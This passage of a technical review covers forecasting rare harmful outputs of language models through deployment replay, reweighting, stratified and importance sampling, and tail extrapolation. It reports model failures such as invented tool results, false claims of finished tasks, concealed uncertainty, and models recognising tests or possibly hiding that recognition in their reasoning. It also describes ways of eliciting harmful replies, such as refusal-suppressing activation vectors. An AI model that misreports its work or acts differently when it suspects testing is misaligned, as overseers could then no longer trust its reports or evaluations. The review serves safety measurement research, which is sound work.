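Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted better than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the other 9. But those 11 categories are by definition the ones for which the previous rate was a bad forecast, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. Still, using the previous rate as the forecast can never indicate a change, and advance notice of a change may be what a developer most needs.

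The registered analysis also compared simulation with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. For each type of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a line relating test results to production rates in three earlier models, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. Simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were sometimes far off. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, which gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4.

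### Errors from contexts and errors from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because the replayed conversations differ from the ones the new model will receive, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own. Then

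forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate].

The first ratio measures the population error, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the environment error, because the conversations come from the same deployment but the simulated environment replaces the real one.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. Had it matched deployment exactly, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT.

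Reweighting cannot correct the error from the simulated environment. Perfect weights would give a pool the same mix of contexts as the new model's real use, which is the mix behind r(5.4→5.4). But the environment error would remain in full, so an evaluator using those weights and the same simulated environment would still have underestimated calculator hacking at least eightfold.

Better weights can make a forecast worse by removing one of two errors that cancel out. Suppose the mix of replayed conversations halves the estimated failure rate and the environment doubles it. The forecast is then correct by luck, and fixing only the mix would make it double the true rate.

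Reweighting helps more when an evaluator starts from a less representative pool. Williams and colleagues had little population error to remove because they used recent ChatGPT conversations. There is far more to remove from a set of deliberately difficult prompts, such as Challenging Prompts.

### Making the environment more faithful

The replay environment has become more faithful since the study, at least for ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when GPT-5.5's conversations were replayed with GPT-5.5 itself, the resulting rates of disallowed content were off by a median factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with noise. This check did not cover the tool-related categories, such as calculator hacking.

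To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. The only statistically significant changes were a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a reduction of about 40% in disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

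Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

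A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might have done better. An outside evaluator usually has none of these records, so would struggle to reproduce the environment even with an excellent estimate of the task mix.

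### Replaying public conversations

An outsider can replay the public WildChat logs instead of private conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 across categories and models, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The difference in forecast scores was statistically significant (p = 0.00014).

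The average error was 2.44-fold, which is surprisingly small for conversations that were two to three years old. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would fail more often in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but not accurate enough for most release decisions.

The WildChat conversations were unweighted, so these errors provide a baseline for testing reweighting. Weights that made WildChat as good as the recent private conversations for predicting harm rates would reduce the average error from 2.44-fold to about 1.75-fold. Weights based on a few published usage shares would probably reduce it less.

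Sheahan and Carroll ran a broader version of the test with five models and 19 categories. 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, so if an outsider estimates a rate of 10 per 100,000, anything from about 1 to 110 per 100,000 is plausible. They also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rates and once by production rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so WildChat rates reflect real differences between models and not only fixed differences between categories.

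Six of Sheahan and Carroll's categories relate to agentic work, including invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few very large errors probably explain much of that ratio, because the average error they report across all misalignment categories is only 3.6-fold. Even so, WildChat is clearly a poor basis for predicting agentic failures.

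Reweighting is unlikely to help with these failures, because it cannot add the long tool tasks that WildChat lacks. If a sample did contain a few tool tasks, the estimate for all agentic use would depend on those few. They would also date from 2024 or earlier and lack the long chains of file edits and searches that a 2026 agent performs. An evaluator has to collect or simulate such tasks before weighting them.

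Some tool failures appear when old conversations are replayed, because a new model can use a tool to answer an old question. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. A simple arithmetic question is enough to trigger it, and WildChat contains many of them. Replay can therefore reveal a new failure if the logs contain the context that triggers it.

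Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a model meant to deceive. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average WildChat error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when graders could not see this reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

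### Prompts that look like tests

Replayed conversations also look real to the model, an advantage that reweighting cannot provide. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Traditional test sets were easy to recognize from features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

A similar gap appears in the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests.

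Models sometimes suspect a test even when given tasks replayed from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI considers another measure more informative, which is how often a judge model mistakes the simulated run for the real one. This happened 42.6% of the time. The company also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, so it may sometimes recognise a test without writing this down.

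In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter wrote that tool errors and unexpected file changes can prompt a model to say it suspects a test, in both real and simulated use. An evaluator who builds agentic tasks by hand should therefore expect a poor tool simulator to raise the model's suspicion as well as distort the results.

### Outside scrutiny

No group outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the forecasts. OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and only OpenAI has the production conversations. The company still uses the method, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes it among the company's measures.

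An outsider could replay WildChat with one of the tested models and compare the results with the published production rates. But a fair comparison would need OpenAI's grading instructions, and it would not be a blind forecast because the rates are already public.

Using the same grader to label simulated and real replies also limits what the existing results can establish. If the grader misses half of the dangerous replies in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. Detecting this error would require human labels on a sample of real replies.

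### A test of reweighting

A company could test reweighting directly at its next release, at little extra cost if it already runs deployment simulation. It would make three forecasts of the new model's failure rate in each category:

- from a random sample of WildChat conversations, without weights;
- from the same sample, with minimum-KL weights that match the published usage shares;
- from recent private conversations, without weights.

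The first two forecasts would use the same replies, so any difference between them would come from the weights. All three would use the same model, environment and graders. Before the release, the company would freeze the grading instructions, the usage shares, the classifiers that sort WildChat conversations into the published categories, and the weights. The shares would have to cover the same products and users as the production counts, and the constraints could not include any published harm rate. An outside auditor should hold the production counts until all the forecasts are final.

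The score would be the binomial negative log-likelihood. In a made-up example, graders find 84 failures in 700,000 real replies, or 12 per 100,000. The last column shows how much each forecast's total score over all the replies exceeds the best possible total.

| Forecast | Failures per 100,000 | Excess score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, unweighted | 30 | 49.0 |
| WildChat, weighted | 15 | 2.3 |
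| Recent private conversations | 10 | 1.3 |

A forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if a single failure occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to each count, and the weighted forecast would need an equivalent rule, also fixed in advance. Because common failures dominate the average score, the company should report each category separately and give a second average for categories that were rare in the previous model. It should also use all of WildChat's million conversations. At GPT-5.4's production rate for unsafe help with self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain about four failures and the full set about 37, so much rarer harms need other methods.

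The comparison should include the previous model's published rate as a fourth forecast, because deployment simulation has not yet outperformed it overall. It should also cover more than one release, because a single category decided the result for GPT-5.4.

If the weighted WildChat forecast were clearly more accurate than the unweighted one and nearly as accurate as the private one, published usage shares would contain most of the information about contexts that these forecasts need. Outsiders could then make useful estimates without private conversations, and companies would have a strong reason to publish the shares regularly. If its accuracy were about halfway between the other two, the categories with the largest remaining gaps would show which further statistics to publish, such as a breakdown of distress messages by conversation length.

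If the weights made no difference but the private conversations still predicted better, that would suggest that the published shares leave out the features that cause failures. The company should first check the effective number of failures, since a few heavily weighted conversations could add enough noise to hide a real improvement. If the weighted forecast were worse, there would be two more possible causes. The classifiers might sort WildChat and production conversations differently, or the weights might have removed a population error that had been cancelling an environment error.

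If all three forecasts are equally poor, the company could replay the new model's own conversations after release, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. If the forecast from those conversations is also poor, the problem is mainly in the environment, and better weights would not fix it. If the previous model's rate beats every other forecast over several releases, publishing past failure rates would help outsiders predict harm rates more than any reweighting of old conversations would.

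## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the sample

If a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, a company that replays a million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no cases, because (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 is about 0.905. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 cases daily.

A sample with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If n randomly drawn conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For a million conversations, the limit is 3 per million, 30 times the true rate in this example. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million takes 30 million conversations with no failures, and if the harm really occurs at that rate, only 5% of samples that size would contain none.

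The rule of three does not apply to a weighted pool. In the earlier pool of 100,000 prompts, ten distress prompts represented 0.2% of real use. Ten replies without a failure only rule out failure rates above 26% on such prompts, so distress messages could still contribute 52 failures per 100,000 messages. Applying the rule to the whole pool would give a limit of only 3 per 100,000.

### Sampling risky contexts by design

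Someone with access to real conversations can choose in advance how often to draw each kind. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides real use into groups with known shares W_s, draws n_s conversations at random from group s, and counts k_s failures. The estimated rate and its variance are

rate = Σ_s W_s k_s/n_s, variance = Σ_s W_s² p_s(1 − p_s)/n_s,

where p_s is the true failure rate in group s. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true rate over repeated samples. This requires correct shares, random draws within each group, and at least one draw from every group that occurs in real use.

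Suppose distress messages make up 0.2% of use, and the model fails on 1% of them but on only one in a million other messages. The true failure rate is then 2.1 per 100,000 messages, and the evaluator can sample at most 100,000 replies.

| Distress messages drawn | Expected failures | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 (simple random sample) | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 16,600 | 166 | 0.38 |
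| 50,000 | 500 | 0.46 |
| 99,000 | 990 | 3.16 |

The second row shows the best allocation, in which n_s is proportional to W_s√(p_s(1 − p_s)). A simple random sample would need about 15 times as many replies to be as precise. The evaluator has to guess the failure rates to choose an allocation, but a bad guess only reduces precision.

Oversampling can go too far. In the last row, only 1,000 messages represent the other 99.8% of use. In 999 samples out of 1,000, none of these messages fails and the estimate is close to 2.0 per 100,000. In the remaining sample, a single failure raises the estimate to about 102 per 100,000.

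With the best allocation, each distress message gets a weight of 0.012 and each other message a weight of 1.2. Minimum KL would give the same weights to a pool with this composition if the distress share were the only published total. But the distress messages in the stratified sample are drawn at random from real ones, so if 30% of real distress messages are severe, about 30% of those in the sample will be too, even if nobody has measured severity. In an assembled pool, the share of distress messages that are severe may not match the real share.

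A company can also use an imperfect classifier to define the groups. It runs the classifier on all its conversations, counts exactly how many the classifier flags, and samples from both the flagged and unflagged ones. Classifier errors then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the unflagged sample accounts for the cases the classifier missed. An outsider who has only the published flagged share can't do this. Even the company must assume that next month's users will send the new model similar messages.

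Importance sampling is the general form of this idea. The evaluator draws case x from a chosen distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and gives it the weight p(x)/q(x). The evaluator computes these weights from two known distributions, rather than inferring them from a few totals as with minimum-KL weights.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

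Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that at high scores log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. The score that only one query in n exceeds is the one where S(ψ) = 1/n, so they forecast it as −(log n + b)/a.

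Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same percentage. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and one in 100,000 will have at least about 1 in 2,400.

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer or a key word from it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores.

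| Quantity forecast | Average error of tail fit, orders of magnitude | Average error of log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities from up to 500 sampled replies per query, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

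The last quantity in the table is the closest to a deployment rate. For example, if the chance of at least one harmful reply to 100,000 queries is 63%, the average rate is about 1 per 100,000. But these deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, and the queries for both came from the same source. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real messages would extrapolate a thousand times further, and the messages would come from a different population than the prompts.

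### When the tail fit goes wrong

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the tail fit is normally biased upwards, which is the better direction of error for a safety forecast. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches a higher score before it falls to 1/n. If the true tail is exactly a straight line and the deployment is 100 times larger than the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the average maximum for a deployment 4.6 times that size.

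The bias can reverse when the evaluation set misses a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the rest. If such queries make up a share ε of use, the probability that they are absent from m evaluation queries but present among N deployment queries is about

e^(−mε) (1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one query in 10 million is dangerous, and the evaluation uses a million queries for a deployment of a billion, the chance that the evaluation contains no dangerous queries is again about 90%. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and carry no information about the dangerous ones. Correcting the forecast by a fixed amount, or by an amount that depends only on the forecast, cannot supply this information.

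Real tails also differ in shape. Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat conversations on several measures, including length and toxicity, and used the scores of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The average forecast was too low for some measures and too high for others. They think some of the forecasts were too high because the scores had a ceiling, and a straight line can extend past it.

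Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the first, and penalise the squared error of its forecasts for the second. On its own, this penalty often made models predictable by making them worse. They therefore block any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk, and add a second penalty to preserve the model's other behaviour.

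They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. This training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than 20-fold. Both made leaks extremely unlikely, but ordinary training changed the model's replies to normal prompts over 100 times as much. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the error fell only 1.44-fold on average in three runs, partly because it was smaller to begin with.

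The training prompts included the same kind of optimised attack as the test, so the experiment does not show that training helps with dangers nobody has thought of. Outside evaluators also usually cannot retrain the model.

### Measuring very small output probabilities

The tail fit and a direct estimate of the deployment rate would both benefit from a way to measure, with little compute, the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. Importance sampling suits this because a language model assigns an exact probability to every reply it generates. The evaluator can sample from a copy of the model altered to produce harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

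Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much testing a single reply per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply. With 10,000 random replies per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

To estimate these probabilities from fewer replies, they added a vector to the model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse. Sampling from this altered model matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

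Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much smaller probabilities by training the altered copy. They write the variance of the estimate as

(μ²/N) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where μ is the true probability, N is the number of samples and r is how often the copy produces the event. The term χ² measures how unevenly the copy has amplified the different ways in which the event can happen. If μ is 10⁻⁷, r is one half and χ² is 1, then 128 samples give a standard error of 15% of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about 430 million samples for the same precision.

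Keeping χ² small is difficult. If the copy learns only one way to produce a harmful reply, the evaluator may see many harmful replies with similar weights and still get an estimate that is far too low. Yang and colleagues limit this problem by penalising the copy for moving away from the original model, but they acknowledge that an evaluator cannot use the observed weights to find ways of producing harmful replies that the copy never uses.

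Their main tests estimated the probability that a given token (a word or part of one) would appear anywhere in a text. They could check these estimates precisely, even for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, by adding up the model's probabilities for the token at each position. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even after accounting for training the copy, the average efficiency gain was more than 800-fold.

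This is the strongest result for rare outputs so far, but a token is a much simpler target than a harmful reply. When the event required three tokens in a set order, the gain was at most 35-fold after accounting for training compute, and for the most common such event the method used about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling. Training also needs a signal that increases as the model gets closer to the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then destroys data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which is necessary for the harm but does not guarantee it.

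Two other groups avoid training an altered copy. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt methods from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). Their sampler was accurate for moderately rare events in a comparison by Yang and colleagues, but it found none with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel from the original model. At intervals they copy unfinished replies that look likely to become harmful and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. For a toxic story with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the probability.

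The method of Liu and colleagues does have an advantage when the definition of a harm changes after sampling. When they widened their definition of a toxic story, the probability of one rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 28.9 × 10⁻⁵. Most versions of their method estimated the new probability to within about 2%, while two methods that had targeted the old definition during sampling gave estimates about 60% too low. A company using the method could therefore reuse its samples after revising its grading instructions.

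### Rare inputs

A harm may also be rare because few inputs trigger it, even if the model fails on every one of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the probability that a given token is the model's most likely next token on a random input. Earlier importance samplers searched for such inputs directly, but often found none for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero.

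Parulekar and Liu search the model's internal activations instead, using multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for nine thresholds, the final probability is 10⁻⁹. On small models with one to four layers and probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, their method often beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

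Their method needs a statistical model of the activations that typical inputs produce. An evaluator could fit this model to a reweighted pool, but the model would then have to describe activations far rarer than any in the pool, and the evaluator cannot use published usage shares to confirm that it does.

### Combining the estimates with weighted contexts

In a reweighted pool, an evaluator can replace each prompt's single pass or fail with its estimated failure probability pᵢ. The deployment rate is then

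Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This removes most of the noise from sampling replies but does not correct errors in the mix of contexts, such as a wrong share of messages expressing severe distress.

The tail fit can use weights too. The evaluator replaces a query's rank with the total weight of all queries that score at least as high, divided by the total weight of the pool. In the earlier made-up example, half the prompts in the pool are adversarial, compared with one in a thousand messages in real use, so each adversarial prompt gets a weight of 0.002. If the ten riskiest prompts in a pool of 1,000 are all adversarial, together they represent 1 in 50,000 real messages. An unweighted random sample would need 500,000 messages to include ten that far into the tail. The gain is real only if the pool's adversarial prompts are as dangerous, on average and at the extreme, as the ones users send.

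Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A careful measurement of one prompt is therefore a poor estimate for a whole category, and evaluators need many wordings of each dangerous request, preferably from real users.
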